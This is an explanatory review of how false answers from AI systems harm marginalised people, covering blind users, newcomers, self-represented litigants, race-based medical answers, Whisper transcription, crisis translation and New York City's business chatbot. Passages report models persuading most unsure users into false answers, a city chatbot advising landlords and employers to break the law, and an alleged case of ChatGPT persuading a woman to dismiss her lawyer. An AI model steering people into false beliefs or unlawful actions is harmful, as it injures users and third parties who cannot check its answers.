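Education may affect how readily readers accept a false answer, because people with little background in a subject know fewer facts that could clash with it. *AI as a Partner in Learning about, Doing, and Engaging with Science* (2026) makes this argument and cites research in which people with little expertise in a task followed wrong AI advice more often. It predicts that giving a whole class the same AI tools would widen the gaps between students. Shi and colleagues cite a study of manipulative web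 design in which less educated people were more susceptible to subtle tricks, but that study did not involve language models, and people in every group were highly vulnerable.

People who rated their own expertise more highly did not resist the adviser better in the experiments by Jones and colleagues, and were not measurably better at spotting errors in those by Steyvers and colleagues. However, few participants were real experts, and only 3% of the self-ratings that Jones and colleagues collected were "advanced". People who liked effortful thinking did resist better, though the effect was modest. Neither study shows how that trait varies between social groups.

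Knowledge about AI has a similarly uncertain effect. *Four Types of LLM Reliance and Their Predictors Among Undergraduate Writers* (2026) found that students at a minority-serving American university used language models more strategically in their writing if they knew more about AI, but this doesn't show whether they were less likely to believe false answers. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), spending about 15 minutes playing the part of a model being trained made people harder to persuade. But their AI literacy scores did not predict who was persuaded, so the exercise may not have worked by improving AI literacy.

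Some groups may distrust AI more because institutions have treated them badly, and one might expect this to protect them. The evidence on persuasion gives little support for that hope:

- *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) found that neither trust in language models nor familiarity with them changed how far people moved towards a model's political position.
- In *The persuasive power of large language models* (2026), labelling a model as foreign made people see it as less trustworthy in a human sense, but did not reduce their trust in it as a working tool or its power to persuade them. Trust did not predict their later attitudes in three of the four conditions.

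Both studies concern opinions, and people may treat factual answers differently. The studies also measured distrust only among people who had agreed to talk to a model. Distrust may protect people better by keeping them from asking a model at all, although they then miss its correct answers too.

*Not Like Us, Hunty* (2025) found that speakers of African American English relied more on a model that wrote Standard American English than on one that imitated their dialect, mainly because the imitation seemed unnatural or disrespectful. Standard English may therefore signal competence even to people who speak another variety. The result does not show whether these speakers of African American English relied on either model more than white Americans would.

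Marginalised people may be harder to mislead about their own lives. A wheelchair user probably knows more about local step-free routes than most people do, and members of a small community know its customs better than outsiders. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, people who were confident in a correct answer were the best at resisting false arguments. By the same reasoning, outsiders would be more likely than members to believe a false statement about the community, but none of these studies tested this.

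Without feedback, the models in these experiments persuaded 89% of people who had been unsure and 44% of those who had been confidently right. Among unsure people, a more credulous group could exceed the 89% rate by a factor of at most 1.12, because the rate can't go above 100%. Larger differences could come from how often people ask about things they don't know. If these rates held for everyone, but 80% of one group's questions concerned unfamiliar subjects compared with 40% of another's, the first group would believe 80% of the false answers it received and the second 62%. A recent immigrant who has to learn a new country's tax, housing and asylum rules could therefore believe more false answers than a lifelong resident without being more gullible.

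## Who can check an answer, and what a mistake costs them

A false answer does harm when nobody catches it in time. People have four main ways to catch one. They may know enough about the subject to see that something is wrong, find a second source in a language they read well, or ask a professional. Failing that, they may discover the mistake when they act on the answer, as when someone arrives at a clinic and finds that it does not take walk-in patients.

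Marginalised people often lack one or more of these ways to check an answer. Recent immigrants know less about local rules, and speakers of low-resource languages have fewer sources to consult. People without insurance or savings may have no doctor or lawyer to ask. The outcome often comes too late to help, since a refusal letter can be the first sign of a missed deadline. Sometimes the outcome doesn't reveal the mistake at all, as when an underpaid worker never learns what the legal wage was. In the persuasion experiments, people's trust in a source did not match its accuracy when they had no feedback.

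Losing several checks at once matters more than losing one. Suppose each of the four checks independently catches 40% of errors. Someone with all four would miss 13% of errors (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6), while someone with only one would miss 60%, or 4.6 times as many. The 40% is invented, and real checks miss some of the same errors. For example, a second chatbot may have learned the same mistake from the same web pages, so its agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

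People who can check an answer don't always do so. Some lawyers, for example, have cited invented cases that they could have looked up. For *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025) surveyed 187 users of language models, mostly in Germany and Switzerland. About two thirds said they had come across a hallucination, and 14% were unsure. Such a survey can count only the errors that people noticed, probably because they knew enough to spot them.

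### Images that the user cannot see

Many blind people use apps that describe photographs, read labels aloud and answer questions about both. They can't compare the answer with the image, so they look for other evidence. Alharbi and colleagues (2024) interviewed 26 blind or partially sighted Americans in autumn 2023 about how they check answers, for *Misfitting With AI*. Only seven used an app built on a language model, but the same methods of checking apply to those apps.

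Some participants checked by touch. When an app suggested a package might contain ice pops, one participant could feel it was corn on the cob. Another asked Be My AI, an app that used GPT-4, to read the extension number on an office phone, then rang the number and reached a school counsellor instead. Others asked sighted people, compared several apps or tried an app on familiar objects to learn its weaknesses.

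These methods fail when a false description is plausible and nothing contradicts it. One app read "10/01" in a work document as a deadline of 1 October, when the deadline was 10 January. Comparing apps can reveal a mistake without identifying the correct answer. A participant who photographed a room got "clock" from one app and "hat" from another, and could not tell whether either was there.

Newer models describe images much better, but they still make mistakes that are hard to notice. In *How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information*, Gonzalez Penuela, Jung and colleagues (2026) followed 20 experienced users of image-description apps for two weeks. Their test app, which used GPT-4o, scored 2.9 out of 3 for the accuracy of its first descriptions. But 22.2% of its answers to follow-up questions were wrong, as were 34.6% of those about text and graphics. Errors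 included wrong addresses, cooking times and doses of medicine, such as 100 mg instead of 200 mg.

Participants still rated the app's trustworthiness at 3.76 out of 5. In an earlier study by the same team, an app with an older captioning model scored only 1.96 out of 3 for accuracy, and its users were often sceptical of it. This fits the argument that people check better sources less, but the comparison is rough because the two studies used different participants and trust scales.

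In *It's trained by non-disabled people*, Garg, Morgan and colleagues (2025) surveyed 86 blind and partially sighted Americans who used AI to identify products. More than 45% said they would mostly or always rely on AI alone to read a medication label. More than half rarely or never checked a product description with a sighted person. One respondent became suspicious of a medicine and rang the pharmacy only because the prescription was taking too long to run out. Another, whose husband is very allergic to peaches, described an app that confused canned pears with canned peaches.

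Garg and colleagues also tested four models on 1,859 product photographs taken by blind people. The best model identified 98% of products correctly in clear photographs, but only 75% in photographs that were blurred, badly framed or rotated. Sighted people could still recognise the products in all of them. A blind user is therefore more likely to get a wrong answer and has fewer ways to catch it. Someone who can't see that a photograph is blurred also doesn't know which answers to doubt. In interviews for *Explainable AI for Blind and Low-Vision Users* (2026), participants often blamed errors on their own camera work rather than on the model.

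*Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions* (Chen, Iyer and Pavel, 2025) shows how hard it can be to spot unreliable statements in a single fluent description. In its experiment, fifteen blind participants looked for such statements in descriptions of nine difficult images. For some images they heard one description, and for others they got a summary of where nine descriptions from three models agreed and disagreed.

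| | One description | Summary of nine |
|---|---|---|
| Statements flagged as unreliable, per image | 0.53 | 2.62 |
| False statements correctly flagged, in total | 7 | 63 |
| Flagged by mistake, in total | 5 | 13 |
| Rated reliability, out of 7 | 5.78 | 3.93 |

Nine descriptions contain more mistakes to find than one, which explains part of the difference. Comparing descriptions also can't expose a mistake that every model makes. Still, participants who heard only one description had little to judge it by except its detail and wording. One of them judged a description of a chart very reliable because it contained no words such as "perhaps", although it was among the descriptions with the most factual errors.

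Checking can also take a blind person much longer. If a chatbot says to click a button that does not exist, a sighted person usually sees at once that it is missing. According to *Finding the Signal in the Noise* (2026), blind users have to go through the whole interface with a screen reader to find that out.

### Rules in an unfamiliar country

Newcomers can understand an answer and still not know whether it is right. For *Social and Ethical Risks Posed by General-Purpose LLMs for Settling Newcomers* (2024), Nejadgholi, Molamohammadi and Bakhtawar asked ChatGPT questions that newcomers typically ask about life in Canada. They used GPT-3.5, which is now obsolete, so the results are of historical interest, but they illustrate the kinds of error that a newcomer would struggle to catch.

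One question was about the minimum wage in Ontario, which was $16.55. In ten attempts, ChatGPT gave only outdated figures, answering $14.25 seven times and $15.00 three times. A newcomer who accepted a job at $14.25 would lose $92 in a 40-hour week, and the employer would have no reason to correct the mistake. A long-term resident might have heard the current figure from friends or the news.

When the researchers asked for schools or centres for a particular community, ChatGPT also recommended an "Islamic School of Ottawa-Carleton" and an "Arab Canadian Association of Ottawa", neither of which existed. A parent would probably find out before enrolling a child, so the likely harm is some wasted time and perhaps a wasted journey.

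Omissions are harder to detect. The researchers asked ChatGPT in 32 languages which vaccines a newcomer's children should get. Of the 11 vaccines on Canada's official list, it named 91% in English, 55% in Spanish, 45% in Arabic and none in Somali, Tamil, Igbo or Gujarati. The Somali answer gave only general information and advice to contact a vaccination agency, so a parent would at least know that they still had to find out which vaccines to get. The Arabic answer may have been more dangerous, because a list of five vaccines looks complete to a parent who does not know that there are 11.

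Some problems can't be seen in a single conversation. Nejadgholi and colleagues asked what jobs a newcomer with five years' experience could get, changing only the country of origin. The suggested jobs had an average median salary of $46,000 for people from the Philippines, Afghanistan, Ethiopia, Mexico and Venezuela, and $66,000 for people from New Zealand, the United States and three western European countries. An Ethiopian nurse who is offered "nursing assistant" can't know that a German nurse would have been offered "nurse".

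The researchers wrote all these questions themselves, so the study does not show how often newcomers believed such answers or lost money because of them. Service providers told the researchers that newcomers mostly used ChatGPT to fill in forms. The more recent tests of immigration law and Spanish-language voting questions also found many incomplete answers, but they did not measure what happened to people who followed those answers either.

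### Going to court without a lawyer

Court decisions are a rare public record of false answers that people believed and acted on. When someone files a document citing a case that a chatbot invented, the judge or the opposing lawyer may notice, and the court may write a decision about it. Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, collects these decisions in a database. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* put the total at 712, about 90% of them from 2025. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) reports that a public tracker listed 2,203 court matters by October 2026, including 1,264 from that year.

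Most of the US cases in Charlotin's database come from people who represent themselves (pro se litigants), according to an October 2025 analysis by Stanford researcher Riana Pfefferkorn, quoted by Willison (2025). This does not show that they make such mistakes more often than lawyers, because nobody knows how many people in each group use chatbots for their filings. The count also leaves out invented cases that no one noticed.

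Reading a brief carefully does not reveal an invented case. Bloomberg Government's *Pro Se Workers' AI Assists Lead Courts to Warnings, Sanctions* quotes Vera Scanlon, a federal magistrate judge in New York, on a brief that at first "seemed to make a lot of sense" but cited cases that did not exist. If such a brief can seem sensible to a judge, its author has little chance of finding the fake cases by rereading it.

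Anyone who uses AI to prepare a legal argument has to look up each case it cites. *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026) notes that people without lawyers lack access to commercial legal databases and often don't know that AI can invent cases. Free websites hold many court decisions, so someone who knows about the problem can often find out whether a case exists. It is harder to tell whether a real case supports the argument or has since been overturned.

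Some courts give everyone the same duty to check what they file. In New York, anyone who signs a filing takes responsibility for it, whether or not they have a lawyer. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) describes this as a burden on the people least able to use the justice system. The paper found no research on whether people without lawyers can judge the quality of legal text written by AI.

Courts do not always punish the mistake. Bloomberg Government's *Big Law Grapples With AI-Fueled Pro Se Surge, Rising Legal Costs* reported in 2026 that courts had fined at least 24 self-represented people in the United States since mid-2023, few compared with the hundreds of decisions. Charlotin lists three invented cases and one misrepresented case in *Young v. Happy Money*, a bankruptcy appeal from April 2026, but no penalty. For many litigants, the greater loss may be the argument that relied on the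 invented case, or the credibility of the rest of their filing.

### Who uses a chatbot in place of a professional

Surveys suggest that better-off Americans use chatbots for health more, but that poorer users more often do so because they can't afford a doctor. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) reports that 34% of American adults had used a chatbot for at least one health purpose by June 2026. Pew Research Center's *Asian Americans and younger adults are among the most likely* breaks this figure down by group. KFF (2026), a health policy organisation, asked a similar question in its March poll on health information and trust. Gallup's late 2025 survey, described in *Americans Turning to AI to Supplement Healthcare Visits* (Raynes and Maese), covered people's reasons for using chatbots.

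| Measure | Survey | Result by group |
|---|---|---|
| Ever use chatbots for health | Pew Research Center | Lower income 28%, upper income 48% |
| Ever use chatbots for health | Pew Research Center | High school or less 23%, college degree 44% |
| Ever use chatbots for health | Pew Research Center | White 29%, Black 35%, Hispanic 39%, Asian 56% |
| Used AI for mental health in the past year | KFF | Uninsured 30%, insured 14% |
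| Used AI for mental health in the past year | KFF | White 12%, Hispanic 19%, Black 21% |
| Used AI because they could not pay for a doctor's visit | Raynes and Maese | Household income under $24,000: 32%; $180,000 or more: 2% |

The last row covers only people who had used AI for health in the previous 30 days. Poorer people are less likely to be in that group, so the gap is narrower in the population as a whole. If Pew's rates of use applied to Gallup's income groups, about 9% of poor adults and 1% of rich ones would be using AI because they could not pay for a visit. These estimates are rough because the surveys define income and use differently.

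KFF found a smaller but similar pattern. Among people who had used AI for health, 19% said the cost of seeing a provider was a major reason, compared with 32% of those with incomes below $40,000. Insured and uninsured people were equally likely to ask about physical health, so the gap between them was in questions about mental health.

Most users see a professional, who may catch a mistake. In the Gallup survey, 84% had done so, and 14% had skipped a visit because of the AI's answer. Gallup puts the number who skipped a visit at 14 million. That seems too high, because Gallup also estimates that 66 million adults have ever used AI for health, and 14% of them would be about 9 million. It isn't clear from the survey how many of the people who skipped a visit needed it. In KFF's poll, 58% of people who had asked about physical health followed up with a doctor or other provider, compared with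 42% of those who had asked about mental health. The groups that use AI most for mental health may therefore be using it for questions where a professional is less likely to correct a mistake.

In KFF's June 2026 poll, people with higher incomes or college degrees were more confident that they could tell whether health information from a chatbot was true, though this does not show that they were better at it.

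These surveys provide little information about language. KFF's March poll included 75 interviews in Spanish and the rest in English, and Pew's figure for Asian Americans covers only English speakers. The results leave out people who speak neither English nor Spanish, who may have the fewest other sources.

### Why the same mistake costs some people more

Suppose two people follow the same wrong answer and each lose $500. One has $5,000 in savings and can cover the loss. The other has only $100 saved, so they can't pay the full rent. They may then face late fees and eviction, and the next landlord may refuse them because of the eviction record.

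If a mistake causes a direct loss of $500, someone who can cover it loses only that amount. Someone who can't cover it may be unable to pay the rent, and if the consequences cost another $5,000, they lose $5,500, or 11 times as much. Halving the direct loss to $250 would halve the first person's total but reduce the second's by less than 5%, because they still couldn't pay the rent. These figures are invented, but the same reasoning applies to legal status. A citizen who sends a form late may pay a penalty, while an immigrant who does so may lose the right to work or to stay in the country.

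People can partly protect themselves by being more careful when more is at stake. A blind participant in *Explainable AI for Blind and Low-Vision Users* would not trust AI completely about medicine, and 11% of the users surveyed by Ryser and colleagues described adjusting their trust in this way. But this works only if people know the stakes are high. The asylum applicant who had never heard of the one-year limit had no reason to be especially careful about dates. Caution is also less useful to someone who has nobody to check with.

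Not every mistake does more harm to poorer people. A lawyer who cites an invented case can lose clients or a licence, while a self-represented litigant may only get a warning. People with property or investments can also lose more money by following bad advice. The argument about unequal harm is strongest when an error threatens something that people can't easily replace, such as a home, an income or the right to remain. None of the surveys or tests described here measured such losses by income or legal status, so the size of the difference is unknown.

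### The comparison with no advice

Besides comparing groups, we can compare how each person would fare with and without a chatbot. Many people have no lawyer to consult. The Law Reporters' *Justice by Chatbot?* cites a 2022 report by the Legal Services Corporation, which funds legal aid in the United States, estimating that low-income Americans got no help or not enough help with 92% of their civil legal problems. Even an imperfect model could therefore be most useful to people with the least access to legal help.

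Suppose one group has lawyers and gets 90 of every 100 legal questions right, while another has no lawyers and gets 20 right by asking friends. A chatbot that answers 75 correctly would give the second group 55 more right answers, but would give the first group 15 fewer if they used it instead of their lawyers. Each of the chatbot's 25 wrong answers could still harm the second group more than the first. Evidence of unequal harm is therefore not by itself a reason to keep chatbots away from poor people.

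The strength of this objection depends on what people would do without a language model. Someone about to abandon a valid claim has little more to lose, so a wrong answer may only waste their time. But people who would have stayed with a competent lawyer or seen a doctor can end up much worse off. In one lawsuit reported by Bloomberg Government, an insurer alleges that ChatGPT persuaded a woman to dismiss her lawyer and reopen a disability settlement.

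Some evidence supports the objection. Apps based on language models describe images far better than older ones did. Of the blind people surveyed by Garg and colleagues, 55.8% preferred to use only AI when personal privacy mattered most, because a human helper would learn about their private affairs. In the Gallup survey, 46% of users said AI had made them more confident in talking to a provider, and 22% said it had helped them identify a problem earlier. These are users' own impressions, and 11% also reported advice they believed was unsafe. Judge Scanlon has seen pleadings from people without lawyers improve, despite the invented cases.

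*The New Pro Se* (2026) examined complaints filed in American courts by people representing themselves, and used a detector to flag text that AI had probably written. The flagged complaints contained more citations, but courts dismissed them more often, and the people who filed them were no more likely to win.

This does not prove that AI hurt anyone's case, because chatbots may have encouraged people with weaker claims to file. Suppose that 100 people file without AI and 10 win, while 100 others, who would otherwise have given up, file with AI and 4 win. AI-assisted complaints then succeed less than half as often, yet four people have won who would have got nothing without AI. The other 96 have spent time and perhaps money on a losing case. Comparing only the people who filed can't show whether this happened or AI made good cases worse.

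A randomised trial avoids this problem because chance decides who uses the model. In *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (2025), Bean and colleagues gave 1,298 people descriptions of medical situations. Participants had to identify a condition that might explain the symptoms and decide what to do, such as call an ambulance or stay at home. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, and the rest used any source they liked.

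When the researchers gave the same situations directly to the models, the models identified a relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right course of action 56.3% of the time. People using the models identified a relevant condition less than 34.5% of the time and chose the right course of action less than 44.2% of the time, no better than people using other sources. A model's test accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how much it helps people. Users have to describe the problem fully and recognise the right suggestion in the reply, and both are harder for someone who does not know which details matter.

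The trial is weaker evidence about people who have nobody to ask. Its control group could use other sources, including the web, so it did not compare using a model with having no advice. It also used fictional situations and models from 2024, and newer models may ask better questions and give clearer recommendations. To test the objection directly, researchers would need to offer a current model to some people who lack a doctor or lawyer and compare their health or legal outcomes with those of similar people who did not get it.

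Few people seem to choose between a chatbot and no help at all. *What AI Chatbots Can Teach Us About Unmet Legal Needs*, by the British law reform charity JUSTICE, describes a survey of 3,287 people in the winter of 2025–26. Of the 1,428 who had recently had a legal dispute, 233 had used a chatbot for help, and only 6% of those 233 had used nothing else. Chatbot users drew on an average of 3.7 sources of help, compared with 1.9 for the others. They were less likely to have consulted a solicitor (33.9% against 44.6%) but somewhat more likely to have contacted Citizens Advice or a legal advice helpline.

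The chatbot users were also younger and more likely to be male and employed. Because the survey recruited through an online platform, it probably missed many people who rarely use the internet. Like Pew's figures on income and education, the survey suggests that people with the fewest alternatives are not the heaviest users. That limits both how much false answers harm them directly and how much they benefit from correct ones.

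## False output that reaches people through professionals and public bodies

A model's mistake can harm people who have never used a chatbot, because doctors, aid workers, immigration officials and city offices also rely on software that generates text. In these cases, the person who could catch a mistake is usually not the one it would harm.

### Outdated beliefs about race in medical answers

Doctors estimate how well a patient's kidneys work from the level of creatinine, a waste product, in the blood. Until 2021, widely used American equations gave Black patients a higher estimate than other patients with the same blood test result. One equation multiplied Black patients' estimates by about 1.16. A higher estimate suggests healthier kidneys, so the adjustment could delay treatment. In the United States, adults can generally start building up waiting time for a kidney transplant once their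 estimate falls to 20. A Black patient whose estimate was 18 before the adjustment would have had one of about 21 after it, and would have had to wait until their kidneys got worse.

In *Large language models propagate race-based medicine*, Omiye, Lester and colleagues (2023) found that chatbots still recommended using race in this calculation. They put nine questions to GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Google's Bard and Anthropic's Claude, five times each. Two doctors checked every answer for debunked claims about race and found some from all four models. Answers from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 sometimes justified the kidney adjustment with a false claim about Black people's muscle mass, and all four models produced descriptions of racial differences in skin thickness that do not exist. Some of Claude's answers included the false claim that Black and white people have different pain thresholds for biological reasons.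 One of them named a specific receptor, and readers take that kind of detail for expertise.

All four models correctly rejected the notorious claim that white people have larger brains. They did worse on technical questions, where the wording could change the answer. No model adjusted for race when asked simply how to calculate lung capacity, but they did when the question specified a Black man or woman. A doctor who mentioned the patient's race to be thorough would therefore have got a worse answer.

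Some of these answers repeated guidance that had only just changed. According to *Clinical Algorithms and the Legacy of Race-Based Correction*, American and European medical societies endorsed race-neutral lung equations in 2023, the year of the test. Other race adjustments remain in use, and *What Medicine Taught Us About Fairness and What It Missed* (2026) reports at least 42 clinical calculators that include race or ethnicity. Some researchers also warn that removing race from a calculation can widen disparities if race was a strong predictor. A model therefore has to distinguish the adjustments doctors have abandoned from those they still use, although decades of its training text present both as standard practice.

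The models that Omiye and colleagues tested are long obsolete, and nobody seems to have published a rerun of their nine questions on the models of 2026. *Red teaming ChatGPT in medicine to yield real-world insights on model behavior*, published in March 2025, still found racial bias in answers about kidney function, but it too tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Results are more encouraging on AIMS's *MedHELM RaceBasedMed*, a Stanford test in which 13 models judged whether medical answers relied on harmful race-based reasoning, although recognising a bad answer is easier than never giving one. The test's page lists it as saturated, which usually means that the best models score too high for it to tell them apart.

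Other recent studies test whether models treat patients differently by race. Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, gave 17 models the same pain cases and changed only the patient's race and sex, which were stated or suggested by a name. After correcting for the number of comparisons, they found no significant differences by race or sex across the models. The results for opioids were less precise, and one of their two studies could not rule out gaps of about 20 percentage points. The choice of model and settings made a much larger difference. Depending on that choice, the same white male patient received the high opioid dose in 6% to 93% of responses, so a hospital's choice of software could affect his treatment more than his race would.

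In *Assessing and mitigating demographic bias in large language models for diagnostic radiology*, GPT-5 diagnosed patients of different races equally well from text, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash showed a few small differences. With 108 comparisons, chance would produce about five such differences. *Implicit bias in safety-aligned large language models* found that the older ChatGPT-4o often changed its recommendations when researchers altered the demographic labels in real hospital cases. The evidence on unequal treatment is mixed but looks better for some newer models. This evidence doesn't show whether newer models still repeat false beliefs, because a model could treat everyone's pain equally and still recommend an obsolete kidney equation.

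Clear writing is also a poor guide to the quality of medical advice. *InclusionMed* (2026) evaluated 22 current models. On a set of questions from clinicians, its ten top-ranked models all scored higher on communicating with patients than on clinical decisions. In *User Beware*, Hambrick, Dubinsky and colleagues asked free chatbots for antibiotic doses for critically ill patients with kidney failure. The answers sounded confident but varied widely and often contradicted the published evidence.

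### Invented sentences in transcripts

Whisper, a speech-to-text system that OpenAI released in 2022, produces a transcript piece by piece, using both the sound and the words it has already written. It uses those earlier words much as a language model does, so when the sound contains little information, Whisper can add a likely sentence that nobody spoke.

Koenecke and colleagues measured this in *Careless Whisper* (2024), using more than 13,000 clips from AphasiaBank, a research collection of recordings of people with and without aphasia. Aphasia is a language disorder, often caused by a stroke, that makes it hard to find or understand words. According to the summary in *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026), about 1% of the transcripts contained whole phrases or sentences that were not in the audio. Of these inventions, 38% were harmful, for example because they described violence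 or implied a false authority.

Whisper invented sentences more often for speakers with aphasia. Pauses probably explain much of this, since people with aphasia often pause to search for a word. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) notes that Koenecke and colleagues found higher rates of invented text in recordings with long pauses or little speech. A system that handles silence badly can therefore serve disabled people worse, even without any prejudice against them.

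A rate of 1% per clip can add up over a conversation. If a long medical appointment amounted to 100 such clips, each with an independent 1% chance of an invented sentence, the chance of at least one invented sentence would be 63%.

These were research recordings, so the study does not show that anyone received the wrong treatment. In a clinic, a doctor might approve a note based on the transcript, and the next doctor would read the invented sentence as the patient's own words. *Calm-Whisper* (2025) argues that reviewers can recognise and remove most inventions of this kind. Reviewers are more likely to do so if they were in the room or can replay the recording. The difficulty in speaking that helped cause the mistake also makes it harder for a patient with aphasia to dispute the note.

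Researchers have since found several ways to reduce the problem. They mostly test these methods on noise, music or silence, where the correct transcript is blank and any text is invented. The change in *Calm-Whisper* cut invented text on such audio by more than 80% without making speech transcription less accurate. Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026), in *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*, adjusted the model's internal signals and reduced the rate of invented text for a large version of Whisper from 87% to 27%, with slightly more errors on real speech. An earlier test of the same version, before any adjustment, found a rate of 40%, so the rate depends heavily on which sounds researchers use.

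Newer systems have the same fault. In *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026), four of them wrote text for 25% to 36% of noise recordings, while a system trained to recognise uncertain sound did so for 4.5%. Whisper remains in wide use, and some developers train other systems on its transcripts, which could pass on its invented text. These rates can't be compared with the 1% for AphasiaBank, because most of the AphasiaBank clips contained speech. Tests on noise also don't show whether the gap between speakers with and without aphasia has narrowed.

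### Translation in epidemics and asylum cases

A doctor who needs software to understand a patient can't judge whether the translation is right. In *Is Machine Translation Ready for the Next Crisis or Pandemic?*, Bansal, Lewis and colleagues (2026) tested Google Translate, Microsoft Translator and versions of GPT, Gemini and Claude on sentences about Covid-19 in 36 languages. They ran the latest tests in May and June 2026.

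All the systems produced usable translations of major languages such as Spanish and Hindi into English. The worst results were for languages such as Dinka, spoken in South Sudan, and Kanuri, spoken around Lake Chad. For these two, the language models often invented translations for an entire set of medical conversations. Some of these were racist, sexist or violent. Gemini turned a Dinka sentence about antiseptic soap into an instruction to kill people. GPT-5.4-mini turned advice about testing patients with a fever into a statement that people are lazy, foolish and full of hatred.

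Other translation errors don't look wrong. When a speaker of Nigerian Fulfulde was worried about chest pain, Gemini translated their words as "My heart is aching and I am very troubled." A doctor might take that for grief instead of a possible heart attack, and the patient would not know why the doctor had stopped asking about the pain.

Four people compared 42 of Gemini's translations from Dinka with correct English versions. Depending on the rater, they found critical errors in 38% to 60% of the translations and judged 19% to 33% usable.

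Claude Haiku 4.5 declined to translate 62% of the Dinka sentences into English, in some cases with the explanation that it had no reliable knowledge of the language. GPT-4o declined 3% and returned nothing for another 11%. An aid worker who receives a refusal can at least tell that they need an interpreter.

Bansal and colleagues did not observe clinics or aid agencies, so they could not count how often such errors reach patients. The Gemini and Claude models they tested were small, cheap versions, and larger ones might do better. Google Translate had the best scores for Dinka and Kanuri, but its Dinka translations fell below the study's minimum for usable text.

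A translation service can also get worse without its users noticing. Google's translations from Somali into English scored 58 in 2023, 37 in 2025 and 59 in 2026, on a scale where Bansal and colleagues set 45 as the minimum acceptable score. An agency that tested the service in 2023 and relied on the result in 2025 would have been using a much worse translator than it thought.

In asylum cases, officials look for contradictions between a person's accounts, so a single mistranslated word can decide the outcome. The news outlet Rest of World reported in 2023 that a US court had rejected a Pashto-speaking refugee's claim because her written statement did not match her interviews. She had described going through an event alone, but a translation tool had changed "I" to "we" in the statement. A human translator found the mistake after the court's decision.

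This is one case, and the tool may not have been a language model. Nobody seems to have counted such errors. To find an error, someone who reads both languages has to compare the original statement with its translation, and an applicant without a lawyer or an independent translator may have nobody to do that.

### New York City's chatbot for businesses

In autumn 2023, New York City launched a chatbot to help business owners understand the city's rules. The newsrooms The Markup and THE CITY tested it in 2024 and found that some of its advice would lead people to break the law. Quartz quotes the chatbot as saying, "No, landlords are not required to accept tenants on rental assistance." Since 2008, the city has banned landlords from rejecting tenants because they receive this assistance, with some exceptions.

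The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026) lists other errors. According to the chatbot's answers, employers could take a share of their workers' tips and shops could refuse cash, a practice the city had banned in 2020. The answers also gave the wrong minimum wage.

The people who asked these questions would mostly have gained from the wrong answers. The losses would have fallen on tenants with housing vouchers, waiters, and customers without bank cards, who took no part in the conversation. A landlord who prefers tenants without vouchers has little reason to check an answer that suits them, and a rejected tenant may never learn why. The tests show the chatbot's answers, but not how many landlords or employers acted on them.

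Days after the first reports, the chatbot was still on the city's official website, as Offenhartz (2024) reported in *New York City's AI chatbot has been telling businesses to break the law*. Officials improved some answers, limited the questions it would take and told users not to treat its responses as legal or professional advice. In January 2026 the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, called the chatbot "functionally unusable" and said it was costing around half a million dollars. The city had taken it down by 4 February, almost two years after the first reports. Mamdani presented the decision as a way to save money, not as a remedy for anyone who had received bad advice or been harmed by it.

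### A model that checks the clinician

The best evidence that a model can help people by assisting the professionals who serve them comes from Penda Health, a chain of primary care clinics in Nairobi. Most patients there see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a year's internship. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) studied AI Consult, a tool that used GPT-4o to review the officers' notes during visits, in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*.

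After the clinician writes down the symptoms, diagnosis or treatment, the model compares the notes with a summary of clinical guidelines and returns one of three signals. Green means no concerns, yellow marks advice that the clinician may ignore, and red marks a serious safety problem. The clinician has to read a red warning before continuing, but still makes the final decision.

Penda gave the tool to about half its clinicians and compared 39,849 visits with and without it. Independent doctors then checked the notes from a sample of visits for errors.

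| Type of error | Reduction with AI Consult | Visits needed to avoid one error |
|---|---|---|
| Taking the patient's history | 32% | 11.3 |
| Choosing tests | 10% | 27.8 |
| Diagnosis | 16% | 18.1 |
| Treatment | 13% | 13.9 |

These figures imply that the reviewers found a diagnostic error in about a third of visits conducted without the tool, and a treatment error in more than half. A second reader therefore had many mistakes to catch at these clinics. Penda's safety reports contained no case in which the tool's advice actively caused harm.

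It is less clear whether the tool helped patients get better. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients whose clinician had the tool said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. The reviewers judged written notes, so the tool may have improved the notes more than the care, especially for the patient's history. Several of the researchers worked for Penda or for OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o.

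In an earlier version, a capable model and a human decision-maker were not enough. Clinicians had to click a button for advice, did so in only about 60% of visits and often ignored correct suggestions. For the new version, Penda made the reviews automatic and adjusted the thresholds so that clinicians would not see too many unnecessary warnings and start ignoring them all. The benefits grew after managers began encouraging clinicians to use the tool.

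### What separates a useful check from a hidden error

The cases differ in what the professional can compare the output with.

| Use | Who relies on the output | What they can check it against | Who bears a missed error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical question | Doctor | Current guidelines | Patient |
| Transcript | Doctor reading the notes | The recording, if anyone kept it | Patient |
| Dinka translation | Doctor or aid worker | Usually nothing | Patient |
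| City chatbot | Landlord or employer | The law, if they look it up | Tenant or worker |
| AI Consult | Clinician | Their own examination and the patient in the room | Patient |

At Penda, the clinician had formed a view before seeing the model's output, and could then ask the patient another question. If the model missed a problem, the patient was usually no worse off than without the model, unless the green signal made the clinician less careful. A false alarm did harm only if it led the clinician to abandon a correct decision. By contrast, a professional using a model's translation or transcript sees the model's version first and may have no other.

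The persuasion experiments by Jones and colleagues suggest that this protection could weaken as people come to trust the tool. At Penda, the share of visits that began with a red signal fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians with the tool. Korom and colleagues take this as a sign that clinicians learned from it, but the clinicians may also have learned which notes avoid a warning.

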